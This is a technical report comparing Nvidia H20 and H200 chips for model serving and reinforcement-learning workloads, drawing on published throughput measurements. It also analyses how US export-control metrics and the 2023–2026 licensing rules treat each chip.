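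### Prompts on H200s, answers on H20s

Operators of large models now usually run prefill and decode on separate servers. A prefill server reads the prompt, builds the KV cache and sends it over the network to a decode server, which writes the answer. On a shared server, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. vLLM's developers point out that the problem is worse when many chips share a model's experts, because one long prompt can delay the whole group.

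Once the phases are separate, each can run on the chip that suits it. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, examines a mixed fleet of H200s and H20s. The AI model has a trillion weights, and requests average 27,000 prompt tokens and 1,024 answer tokens. The researchers calculated the results by entering measured speeds into a mathematical model of the fleet.

| Fleet | Requests per second | Average wait for the first token |
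|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s | 2.11 | 4.44 s |
| 32 H200s for all prefill, 64 H20s for decode | 2.45 | 1.74 s |
| 32 H200s for long prompts, 64 H20s for the rest | 3.24 | 2.22 s |

In the H20-only fleet, nine of the twelve servers had to do prefill, the work the H20 does worst. Giving all prefill to the H200s raised throughput by only 16%, because they couldn't process prompts fast enough to keep the H20s from sitting idle much of the time. The best arrangement sent the H200s only the prompts with more than 19,400 uncached tokens, which made up half the requests. Three H20 servers did prefill for the rest, and five did decode.

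These figures imply that one H200 server does as much prefill as 2.6 H20 servers, far below the theoretical 6.7. Fixed delays are a likely reason. Eight H200s took 0.44 seconds for a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.84 seconds for one 32 times as long, so short prompts leave most of the H200s' speed unused.

Whether the mixed fleet saves money depends on the price of an H200. *Prefill-as-a-Service* reports about 15% more throughput at equal cost, which implies that an H200 costs as much as two H20s. If throughput grows in proportion to fleet size, the advantage disappears when an H200 costs as much as 2.6 H20s, the low end of the price range given earlier. If it costs as much as three, the mixed fleet would serve 8% fewer requests for the same money. It would still start its answers sooner, since the slowest tenth of its requests waited at least 3.5 seconds for the first token, compared with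 9.7 seconds on H20s alone.

A slow network can also rule out a mixed fleet. Moonshot's model has a small cache, so the H200s sent only 13 gigabits per second over a 100-gigabit link between two clusters. MiniMax-M2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, produces about 60 gigabits per second on a single H200 server with 32,000-token prompts. For such a model, the H200s and H20s would have to share a fast local network.

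### Splitting each layer between two chips

ByteDance's *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work more finely, splitting every layer during decode. Attention runs on H20s and the experts run on the L40S, a cheaper Nvidia chip with slow memory. At ByteDance's prices, the L40S offers 4.2 times as much BF16 speed per dollar as the H20, while the H20 offers 2.8 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

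The H20s compute attention for a group of users and pass the results to the L40S chips, which run the experts and send their output back for the next layer. To avoid idle time, the system divides the users into at least three groups and works on one group's attention while it runs another's experts. Many H20s feed each expert, so the experts receive large batches and become compute-bound.

Zhu and colleagues tested three mixture-of-experts models, with 132 to 317 billion weights, on requests from ByteDance's service. The median lengths were 571 tokens for prompts and 159 for answers, and the time limit was 150 ms per token. For the same hardware cost, the mixed system produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens as Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software on H20s alone, and up to 3.24 times as many as vLLM.

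Much of that gain probably comes from the software. On a cluster with only one type of chip, the same system was already 1.28 to 1.90 times as fast as TensorRT-LLM. Zhu and colleagues didn't report running their system on H20s alone, which would have isolated the benefit of adding the L40S.

*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) is less favourable to splitting layers. In its simulation of fleets of rented GPUs with equal budgets, separating attention from the experts never beat an ordinary set-up. One likely reason is that this design sends data back and forth in every layer, and data travels more slowly between the simulated servers than inside them. Separating prefill from decode helped all eight models when answers were 100 times as long as prompts, seven when prompts were 100 times as long as answers, and only four when the two were equal.

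### How agents shift the balance

An AI agent sends a new request after each action, and each request contains the whole history of the task. In *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving*, Jiang, Glušac and colleagues (2026) analysed 357,149 steps by coding agents. The median step added 875 new tokens to 118,656 cached ones and produced 214 output tokens.

The cache cuts the number of prompt tokens the server must process per output token from over 500 to four. This helps the H20, as the H200 would be clearly better without a cache. But the model still has to compare each new token with the whole history. For DeepSeek-V3, this takes at least 500 trillion operations in the median step, nearly as many as the 8,000-token prefill above. Long histories also increase the arithmetic that MLA needs in decode. For such a model, the H200 is still the better choice for agents even when almost everything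 is in the cache.

Newer attention designs remove much of this burden. With one user per chip, Ant Group's H20s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated 77 tokens per second per chip after a 4,000-token prompt and 67 after a million-token prompt. When these models serve an agent whose context is mostly cached, the workload is closer to ordinary decode, and the H20 becomes competitive again.

Large additions are still slow on H20s. In the coding-agent data, one step in a hundred added about 145,000 or more new tokens. This can happen when an agent opens many files or the server has discarded its cache. Processing that many tokens takes at least 4.5 seconds on eight H20s and at least 0.7 seconds on eight H200s, not counting attention. A fleet that serves agents mostly from H20s can therefore benefit from a few H200s for these steps.

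## Reinforcement learning, which mixes both kinds of work

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating text, where an H20 can come close to an H200, and training, where it falls far behind. Newer systems can run the two jobs on separate chips, so a developer can use H20s only for generation. In one experiment with mathematics problems, 24 H20s took over the work of 16 H800s. A developer with only H20s would probably need three to six of them to match each H200.

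### The loop

Each step of reinforcement learning has four parts:

1. *Rollouts.* The model attempts every task in a batch, usually several times.
2. *Scoring.* A program, such as a set of software tests, or another model scores each attempt.
3. *Training.* The training chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
4. *Weight transfer.* The training chips send the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts.

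Many developers compare attempts at the same task with one another. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), an account of how Alibaba's Qwen team and XLang Lab trained a model to operate a computer, gives this formula for how strongly an attempt counts:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of eight attempts pass their tests and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each successful attempt gets +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

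Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for only about a quarter of the arithmetic. Generation still tends to take more than half the time, because decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic speed unused.

Some methods, such as the older PPO, involve more models. *HETRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists six tasks for PPO. The main model generates rollouts, three models evaluate the finished text, and two models train on the results. The three evaluations process complete texts, as prefill does, so they should favour the H200, as training does.

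### Why developers separated the two jobs

The first systems put rollouts and training on separate chips but ran them one at a time, so each group of chips sat idle while the other worked. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers then moved both jobs onto the same chips, which switch between them.

Sharing the chips removes that idle time, but switching between the two jobs also takes time. In an example from *CTRL* (2026), training took 39% of each step and switching another 5%, and no rollouts ran during either. *PlexRL* (2026) reports that loading the data structures used for training back from ordinary computer memory took 19 seconds, and that this takes longer for larger models. Sharing also forces a developer to use the same type and number of chips for both jobs.

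Asynchronous training made separate pools of chips practical. In synchronous training, the rollout chips wait for new weights before starting the next batch, whereas in asynchronous training they start it with the old weights while the training chips work on the previous batch. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a refinement in which the rollout chips pause briefly when new weights arrive, then continue the unfinished attempts with them. Different parts of one answer can therefore come from different versions of the model.

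Zhong and colleagues, from Peking University and StepFun, measured the gains on H800s with a 72-billion-weight model. Separate pools that pass on each attempt as soon as it finishes raised throughput from 1.08 to 1.23 times that of their shared system. Asynchronous training raised it to 1.48 times.

The drawback is that the model learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. Zhong and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model both ways and found that its scores rose almost identically. Longer delays are riskier. Gao and colleagues found that letting rollouts lag by two versions instead of one sped up early progress, but the model took slightly longer to reach the target score.

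The two pools can be far apart. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a model on central servers and generated its rollouts on scattered, untrusted machines. A company with H200s in one data centre and H20s in another could likewise train on the H200s and generate rollouts on the H20s.

Separate pools still leave some chips idle when one pool finishes before the other. In *CTRL*, four H100s divided equally between the two jobs were active 83% of the time. Alibaba's system in *Let It Flow* (2025) reduces this idle time by briefly moving chips from rollouts to training. This works better with H200s than with H20s, since an H20 adds little to a training pool.

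### Where the time goes

Gao and colleagues timed the steps of a model with 8 billion weights learning to fix software on 32 H800s. An average step without failures took 366 seconds:

| Part of the step | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 54% | 198 s |
| Training | 23% | 84 s |
| Starting the environments | 15% | 55 s |
| Other | 8% | 29 s |

An environment is the isolated computer system in which the model edits files and runs tests. Environments run on ordinary processors, so a faster AI chip does not speed them up. When some environments failed to start properly, the average step took 513 seconds, and starting environments took up 78% of the rollout time. Gao and colleagues report such failures in about one in ten steps of their production runs.

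This fixed time narrows the gap between the chips. If generation and training both took six times as long on 32 H20s, the whole step would take only 4.9 times as long. But adding more H20s would not shorten the fixed time, so matching the H200s would still require about six times as many chips.

The share of the work that goes to generation varies with the task. *Let It Flow* cites earlier work that put rollouts at roughly 70% of the total cost. In *OrchestrRL*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics, using 40 H800s for generation and 32 for training. Generation took 1.49 times as long as training, even though it had more chips.

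Scoring attempts usually takes little chip time. Gao and colleagues reserved four H800s for a scoring model and found the chips busy only 7.4% of the time. They recommend renting this capacity as needed.

### Equal spending on H800s, H20s or both

In *AREAL-HEX*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how best to spend a fixed budget. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights to solve mathematics problems, using three groups of chips. The rental prices, $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, come from ByteDance's work on splitting layers between chips.

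| Chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|
| 32 H800s | $169 |
| 88 H20s | $163 |
| 24 H800s and 24 H20s | $171 |

Per dollar, the H20 was 2.72 times as good as the H800 at generation, and the H800 was 3.12 times as good as the H20 at training. An H800 rents for 2.85 times as much as an H20, so the speeds per chip are:

- Generation: 2.85 ÷ 2.72 = 1.05, so one H800 is about equal to one H20.
- Training: 2.85 × 3.12 = 8.9, so one H800 is about nine times as fast as one H20.

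The ratios are nearly the same for all three models. The underlying costs are listed as up to 3.4 cents per token, but that unit must be wrong, because the measured throughput of 24 H800s with the largest model implies about $16 per million tokens. An error in the unit would not affect the ratios.

Yan and colleagues count five H20s as equal to one H800 in computing power, although the standard H800's specifications give a ratio of 6.7. They list the H800 at 756 trillion BF16 operations per second and 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the figures for its slower plug-in version. Their measurements fit the standard version better. With 2 TB/s, an H800 should generate text at about half the speed of an H20, but in their test the H800 was slightly faster.

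The correct ratio of 6.7 is still below the measured 8.9. Yan and colleagues say that training scaled poorly across many H20s, and their servers exchanged data at only 5 GB/s. A small model spread over many slow chips spends much of its time on such exchanges. Ant Group's direct test of the H200 found a ratio of only 2.2 for the training step of a small mixture-of-experts model on single servers. For a large model on a fast network, a ratio between 2.2 and 8.9 is more likely than either figure.

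At equal budgets, the mixed group trained the three models 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone. The H800s alone therefore did 1.5 to 2.1 times as much work per dollar as the H20s alone, and each H800 did as much work as 4.4 to 6.0 H20s. Adding up the costs of generation and training would have predicted a near tie per dollar. The poor scaling probably explains most of the difference.

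Yan and colleagues also looked for the cheapest way to match 24 H800s. A mixed group of 32 chips rented for $86.64 an hour instead of $126.72, with throughput between 3% lower and 6% higher depending on the model. The only mix of 32 chips with that rent is 8 H800s and 24 H20s, so 24 H20s replaced 16 H800s, or 1.5 for each. That ratio was possible because enough H800s remained for the training.

### Tasks with many turns

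Rollouts for agents contain more prefill than rollouts for mathematics, because the model has to read the result of every action. Gao and colleagues used the 8-billion-weight model to compare six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same, on two tasks: GEM-Math, which involves long reasoning and fewer than five turns, and FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game that takes 20 to 100 turns.

| Task | Result | H20s per H800 |
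|---|---|---|
| GEM-Math (mostly decode) | The H20s took 0.49–0.79 times as long as the H800s | 1.5–2.4 |
| FrozenLake (mostly prefill) | The H800s took as little as 0.53 times as long as the H20s | up to 5.7 |

The last column accounts for there being three H20s for each H800. If the H20s take 0.49 times as long as the H800s, one H800 does the work of 3 × 0.49 = 1.5 H20s. If the H800s take 0.53 times as long as the H20s, one H800 does the work of 3 ÷ 0.53 = 5.7 H20s.

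The GEM-Math figures are higher than the 1.05 from Yan and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that a model writes each attempt one token at a time, so six chips can't finish a single long attempt much sooner than two. With small batches, the additional H20s are underused. GEM-Math also has some turns where the model reads a tool's output.

Gao and colleagues then ran a larger test with a mixture of tasks. They always trained on 32 H800s and changed only the chips that generated rollouts, at roughly equal cost. Using 208 H20s was slower than using 72 H800s, and a mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s was fastest. The mix shortened steps by a factor of 1.12 to 1.37 compared with H800s alone and 1.30 to 1.68 compared with H20s alone. Its H20s handled decode-heavy tasks, such as mathematics. Since 208 H20s were slower than 72 H800s, one H800 did the work of at least 2.9 H20s on these tasks, and probably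 three to four.

The researchers also split individual requests, running prefill on H800s and decode on H20s. On software tasks, this made rollouts 3–5% faster for a 32-billion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token, and 11–21% faster for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. Both models did worst with three servers for prefill and one for decode, because the single H20 server slowed the others.

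Alibaba has used the same system to train a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of weights for its coding product Qoder, on more than 3,000 GPUs. Five GPUs generated rollouts for every one used for training. The tasks averaged between 1 and 48 turns, and responses were as long as 46,000 tokens. At that ratio of GPUs, a developer could in principle use slower chips for most of its fleet, as long as the tasks suit them.

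More rollout chips might still have helped. Waiting for enough finished attempts took up to 62% of a step's time, and the longest step lasted an hour and a half. Changing the ratio of the two pools and caching earlier text better made the first 25 steps 1.66 times as fast.

### Sending the weights to another cluster

A developer who puts H20s and H200s in separate clusters must send all the model's weights between them after every step. Zhong and colleagues tested a similar setup, with 32 H20s generating rollouts for a trainer on H800s over an 80-gigabit-per-second link. With a 7-billion-weight model, this setup processed 1.23 to 1.31 times as many attempts per dollar as H800s alone.

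Sending a model's 72 billion weights reportedly took less than 10 seconds, under 2% of the step. In BF16, the weights take up 144 GB, and sending them over such a link would take at least 14 seconds, so the system may have used a smaller format. Even 14 seconds would be short compared with the step.

A slow link can reduce the saving. Yan and colleagues had only 1.5 GB/s between their H800 and H20 servers. Updating the 14-billion-weight model took 113 seconds, compared with 26 seconds on H800s alone, and updates took an average of 13.5% of training time.

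Gao and colleagues avoid most of the wait by sending the weights in pieces while the rollouts continue. For a model with 32 billion weights, this cut the delay to the rollout chips from 157 seconds to 9.6 seconds.

### The longest attempts

A few attempts are much longer than the rest, and the H20 handles these relatively well. In Tan and colleagues' test, most answers had fewer than 7,500 tokens, but a few continued long after the others had finished. The best way to divide the chips changed during a step. Early on, generation was fastest with two H800s sharing each copy of the model, taking 79 seconds compared with 139 for eight. Near the end, eight were faster, taking 165 seconds compared with 208 for two.

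By then, each chip has so few attempts left that it spends most of its time reading weights, and eight chips can read them faster than two. Here the H20 should be only slightly slower than the H200.

Asynchronous systems spend less time in this state. The system in *INTELLECT-3* keeps its batches full by starting a new attempt as soon as one finishes. This improves throughput on any chip, but it helps the H200 more because the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit with much smaller batches.

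The latest work assigns attempts to chips while the attempts are running. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) combined H800s with two cheaper chips, the BI-V150 and the A910X. Its system moves long attempts away from chips better suited to large batches of short ones, and gathers the last long attempts on high-bandwidth chips. It generated up to 48% more tokens than the best alternative, and cut the time within which 95% of attempts finish by up to 64%.

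Li and colleagues did not test the H20, but their method suggests a role for it beside the H200. The H20 has enough bandwidth for long answers but too little arithmetic speed for large batches. A mixed pool should therefore use the H200s for new prompts and large batches, and the H20s to finish long answers. This division would work poorly for models with DeepSeek's MLA, because long texts require a lot of arithmetic in every decode step.

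### From the H800 to the H200

None of these rollout experiments used an H200, so the H200 figures below are inferences from the H800 results. The training ratios stay the same, and the rollout ratios rise by a factor of 1 to 1.43, depending on how much bandwidth limits the work.

The last column of the table gives an estimated ratio for a whole job. The estimate is based on Tan and colleagues' test, in which generation took 1.9 times as much H800 time as training, and on the assumption that training needs 6.7 H20s for each H200.

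| Rollouts | H20s per H800, measured | H20s per H200, rollouts only (inferred) | H20s per H200, whole job (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Yan and colleagues) | 1.05 | 1.05–1.5 | 3.0–3.8 |
| GEM-Math (Gao and colleagues) | 1.5–2.4 | 1.5–3.4 | 3.3–4.8 |
| FrozenLake (Gao and colleagues) | up to 5.7 | about 6 | about 6 |

The estimates could be too low for long texts, because the H200's larger memory lets it run more attempts at once. They could be too high for mixture-of-experts models if the training step leaves as much of the H200 idle as it did in Ant Group's test.

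At the purchase prices given earlier, H20s are cheaper for rollouts when fewer than about 2.6 of them can do the work of one H200. That is clearly true for Yan and colleagues' mathematics problems, clearly false for FrozenLake, and uncertain for GEM-Math. For whole jobs, H20s alone cost at least as much as H200s alone in all three cases.

The best purchase for the mathematics problems would be a mix of H200s for training and H20s for rollouts. The chips would cost roughly 25–40% less than H200s alone, before any losses from weight transfers and idle time. Yan and colleagues measured a saving of 32% with H800s, which is in the same range.

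### When H20s suit rollouts

H20s suit rollouts with short prompts and long answers, such as those for mathematics and other reasoning tasks with few turns. They work best when the model uses grouped-query attention, as the models in these tests do, and when a separate pool of faster chips handles training.

H20s are a poor choice for agents that read a lot between actions. The model in *Qwen-CUA* sees a new screenshot after every action and keeps up to 20 of them. *Qwen-CUA* removes old screenshots ten at a time so that the cached text before them stays valid for several turns. After each removal, the server has to run prefill again on the remaining screenshots.

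Frequent weight updates also add prefill. In Gao and colleagues' system, the rollout chips rebuild the KV cache of every unfinished attempt when new weights arrive. For a chip with 25 attempts of 16,000 tokens in progress on an 8-billion-weight model, this takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or at least 43 seconds on an H20 and 6.5 seconds on an H200 in BF16. Li and colleagues avoid the rebuilding by letting a chip switch to new weights only after its current attempts have finished or moved elsewhere. This saves more time on H20s than on H200s, but the chips then use old weights for longer.

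## What US export limits measure, and how each chip fared under them

The H20 has slow arithmetic and fast memory because the US export limits of October 2023 depended on arithmetic speed and die area but not on memory bandwidth. Nvidia set the H20's arithmetic speed 1.3% below the limit that mattered most. The US government later added bandwidth to its tests, first to stop sales of the H20 in 2025 and then to set a ceiling for chips like the H200 in 2026.

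### Total processing performance and performance density

Both measures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = dense operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the number format

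If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. For the two chips, the calculation is:

- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368 in BF16, and 296 × 8 = 2,368 in FP8
- H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824 in BF16, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8

The two formats give almost the same TPP, so a chip maker can't change it much by choosing which one to quote. The rule uses theoretical peak speeds, so the H20's better utilisation in real training runs doesn't affect its TPP. The H200's TPP is again 6.7 times the H20's.

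The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies (in square millimetres)

TweakTown's performance density figures of 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100 imply a die area of about 816 square millimetres for both chips. The H100's density also applies to the H200. Memory stacks don't count towards the area.

The bureau added the density test to prevent buyers from combining many small chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. Without it, Nvidia could have divided the H200's design into four chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit of 4,800. Each smaller chip would still have a density of 19.4, more than three times the density limit.

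### How far the H20 is below the 2023 limits

The rule sorts data-centre chips into two tiers. An exporter needs a licence to send an upper-tier chip to China, and the bureau refuses by default. For a lower-tier chip, the exporter could instead notify the bureau and wait 25 days to see whether it objected.

| Tier | A chip belongs to the tier if it has | H20's value | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
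| Upper | TPP of at least 4,800 | 2,368 | 51% |
| Upper | TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | density 2.9 | 51% |
| Lower | TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6 | TPP 2,368 | 1.3% |
| Lower | TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2 | density 2.9 | 9% |

The H200 is 3.3 times over both upper-tier limits. The H20 is outside both tiers, so at first Nvidia could ship it to China without a licence or a notification. Another two trillion BF16 operations per second would have put it in the lower tier.

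The density test also helps explain why Nvidia reused the H100's large die for such a slow chip. On a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same arithmetic speed would have given a density above 3.2.

### What the 2023 limits left out

Neither formula includes memory bandwidth or capacity. Nvidia could therefore make the H20 85% slower than the H100 at arithmetic and still give it more bandwidth. It could later release an H20 with 141 GB of faster memory without changing either score.

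Nvidia had responded similarly to the first export limits. The October 2022 rule considered both a chip's arithmetic speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800 with the H100's full arithmetic speed but a slower NVLink. The 2023 rule dropped the test of data exchange speed (National Law Review, 2023), and Nvidia then gave the H20 the full NVLink speed but slow arithmetic.

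TPP was a reasonable choice for the bureau's stated aim of controlling chips for training large AI models, because most training at the time was pretraining, which is limited by compute. The measure became less suitable as developers spent more on reinforcement learning, which also needs memory bandwidth.

The bureau did recognise that fast memory is typical of AI chips. If a Chinese company orders a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the bureau's guidance is that chip factories should treat the order as a warning sign that the chip may need a licence. But the rule doesn't limit the memory's speed.

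### The bandwidth test of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. In a regulatory filing, Nvidia (2025) says the new requirement covers the H20 and any other chip that achieves its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It sets no minimum arithmetic speed, so a chip with half the H20's TPP and the same memory would also need a licence.

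The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a term that may include large AI data centres. In 2023 the bureau asked the public whether commercial data centres would increasingly meet its definition of a supercomputer.

A chipmaker can respond to a limit based on an existing chip's specifications by making another chip just below it. A version of the H20 with 3.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a slightly slower NVLink would be below the original on both figures, but only about 2.5% slower in bandwidth-bound decode. The word "combination" may still let the government restrict such a chip.

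### The two ceilings of January 2026

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. If the chip reaches either limit, the bureau still reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

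| | TPP | Share of the TPP ceiling | Memory bandwidth | Share of the bandwidth ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 GB/s | 62% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 GB/s | 74% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 GB/s | 123% |

The ceilings are about a third above the H200's figures, probably to leave room for AMD's MI325X, a faster chip that the rule also names.

The bandwidth ceiling applies to all memory attached to the processor, whether or not it is in the same package. If the processor reaches memory over an interconnect, that memory's bandwidth can count instead as interconnect bandwidth, which has no ceiling. A designer could in principle use this gap to give a chip more memory bandwidth, but the exporter would have to report the interconnect bandwidth, and the bureau could still refuse the licence.

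Exporters must also have an independent US laboratory test samples from each shipment, and their exports must not delay orders from US customers. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The total TPP of a product exported to China can't exceed half the total shipped to customers in the US. Because both totals cover the same product, at most one chip can go to China for every two shipped to customers in the US.

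The H20 probably can't benefit from this rule, even though the bureau's summary mentions "less advanced chips". The rule applies to chips that already needed a licence under the performance limits, and the H20 is below those limits. Even if the bureau accepted an application, the cap would allow few exports, because Nvidia designed the H20 for China and presumably sells few in the US. The stronger H200 therefore has a published route to approval, while H20 exports still seem to depend on licences under the April 2025 requirement.

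### Sales decisions from 2025 to 2026

- *April 2025.* The licence requirement halted H20 exports to China. MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025) reports that the government told Nvidia on April 14 that it would last indefinitely. In its quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.
- *July and August 2025.* The US government began to issue H20 licences in July, according to Fortune (2025), and in August announced a plan to take 15% of the proceeds. Few sales followed. VectorShift, in a summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, puts H20 sales for the quarter at about $50 million.
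- *December 8, 2025.* President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government.
- *January 2026.* The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the new rule on January 13. It took effect two days later, together with a 25% tariff. The law firm Covington (2026) explains how the two fit together. Only exports from the US qualify for the new policy, so chips made abroad must first enter the country for testing, and the importer pays the tariff. Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions.
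- *August 2026.* The first H200s reached China, after Beijing began to approve imports case by case, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports. They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).
- *November 17, 2026.* Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company no longer ships licensed Hopper data-centre products to China and has no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Beijing had restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on US technology.

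Kress didn't name the H20 in the statement, but it is a Hopper data-centre chip that needs a licence. So as of early December 2026, Nvidia appears to be shipping neither the H20 nor the H200 to China.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule should prevent companies from using such rentals to avoid export limits.

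The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share resources over a network count as one. Operators that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

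The rule also applies when owners change how they use their chips after the original export. Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned buyers.

The limit of 12 million TPP equals the combined TPP of 757 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s whose combined TPP was 2.7 times the limit, and the pretraining run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example would need 43 times as many H200s. But 757 H200s could serve a large model to many users or generate rollouts for reinforcement learning.

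The bureau went back to measuring only arithmetic speed in this rule. The H20 appears to be outside the rule, which applies to chips above the 2023 thresholds. If H20s did count towards the limit, a Chinese company could rent 5,067 of them, with 5.6 times the total memory bandwidth of the 757 H200s that the limit allows.

The April 2025 licence requirement covers H20 exports to China and other embargoed countries, and to companies with headquarters there. On this reading, the non-Chinese owners of a data centre elsewhere could buy H20s without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies.

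### A measure that would track training value

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth. Two hypothetical chips with the H20's die, arithmetic speed and memory capacity would each have a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of 2.9. The 2023 rule would treat them identically even if one had 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the other had 4 TB/s.

| Work | Chip A | Chip B | How many times as fast B is |
|---|---|---|---|
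| Reading a 10,000-token prompt (Llama 3 70B, FP8) | 4.7 s | 4.7 s | 1.0 |
| Producing one token for one user | 70 ms | 17.5 ms | 4.0 |
| A reinforcement learning step | 280 min | 100 min | 2.8 |

The last row assumes that chip B spends 60 minutes on bandwidth-bound generation and 40 minutes on training. Chip A takes four times as long for generation and the same time for training.

TPP correctly rates the chips as about equal for pretraining but misses a large difference in their value for reinforcement learning. Bandwidth alone would make the opposite error, since it would rate the H200 only 1.2 times as high as the H20. The January 2026 rule sets separate ceilings for TPP and bandwidth, which exclude chips that are very strong in either. But separate ceilings don't show how much a chip below both is worth, and a cap on total exports or rentals needs a single number that regulators can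 add up.

One candidate is the time a chip would take to complete a fixed reference job:

time = (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) + (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

A chip scores higher the less time it takes. With the reinforcement learning step as the reference job, chip B would score 2.8 times as high as chip A. A regulator would have to choose the mix of operations and bytes, and no single mix suits every developer. In the attention step of DeepSeek's models, for example, arithmetic speed limits both chips, so chip B's extra bandwidth gives it no advantage.

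TPP is also much easier to apply. The 2022 rule didn't define an "operation", and companies complained that they couldn't tell how to calculate a chip's score. The bureau responded with a formula that uses figures from a data sheet. A measured benchmark would bring back some of the uncertainty, because results depend on software, as they probably did in StepFun's test of the H20.

Regulators could also restrict how chips connect. In 2023 the bureau asked for comments on exempting chips that work together in groups of limited size (256, for example) and whose data transfer outside the group is capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. A group of 256 H200s would need about 31 years for the pretraining run in the earlier example, so the limit would effectively prevent pretraining at that scale.

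The same limit would do little to prevent rollouts, because each group can generate text on its own. Even if the limit also covered incoming data, a group could receive the 144 GB of weights for a 72-billion-weight model in about two and a half minutes. The finished rollouts are text and take up little space, so a developer could generate them on many such groups and train on unrestricted chips elsewhere.

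## Frontier training value per exported chip

One exported H200 can do about as much work in a frontier training programme as four to six H20s. The ratio falls towards three for a developer that spends nearly all its chip time on reinforcement learning with long answers. An H200 costs $27,000 and an H20 costs $11,500, so the H200 is the cheaper way to train most frontier models. But a developer that already owns many fast chips can get nearly as much from one more H20 as from one more H200.

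### The exchange rate

A chip's frontier training value is the share of the training of one of the most capable models, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning, that it can complete in a given time. If pretraining takes 10²⁶ operations, one H200 would need about 8,000 years to do it at the utilisation assumed earlier. If reinforcement learning takes as long again, one H200 completes about 1/16,000 of the training per year.

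To value an H20 in the same way, suppose an H200 spends a share s of its time on compute-bound work and the rest on bandwidth-bound work. In one hour it does s hours of the first kind, which would take an H20 6.7 × s hours. It also does 1 − s hours of the second kind, which would take an H20 1.2 × (1 − s) hours. Adding the two gives the exchange rate:

H20s per H200 = 6.7s + 1.2(1 − s)

| Share of H200 time on compute-bound work (s) | Calculation | H20s per H200 |
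|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 + 0 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.35 + 0.6 | 3.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.34 + 0.96 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 0 + 1.2 | 1.2 |

The share s has to be the fraction of the H200's time spent on compute-bound work. An H20 takes much longer over that work, so the same programme has a higher compute-bound share on an H20. If an H20 spends half its time on compute-bound work, s is only 0.15 and one H200 does the work of 2.0 H20s, about half of what the table gives for s = 0.5.

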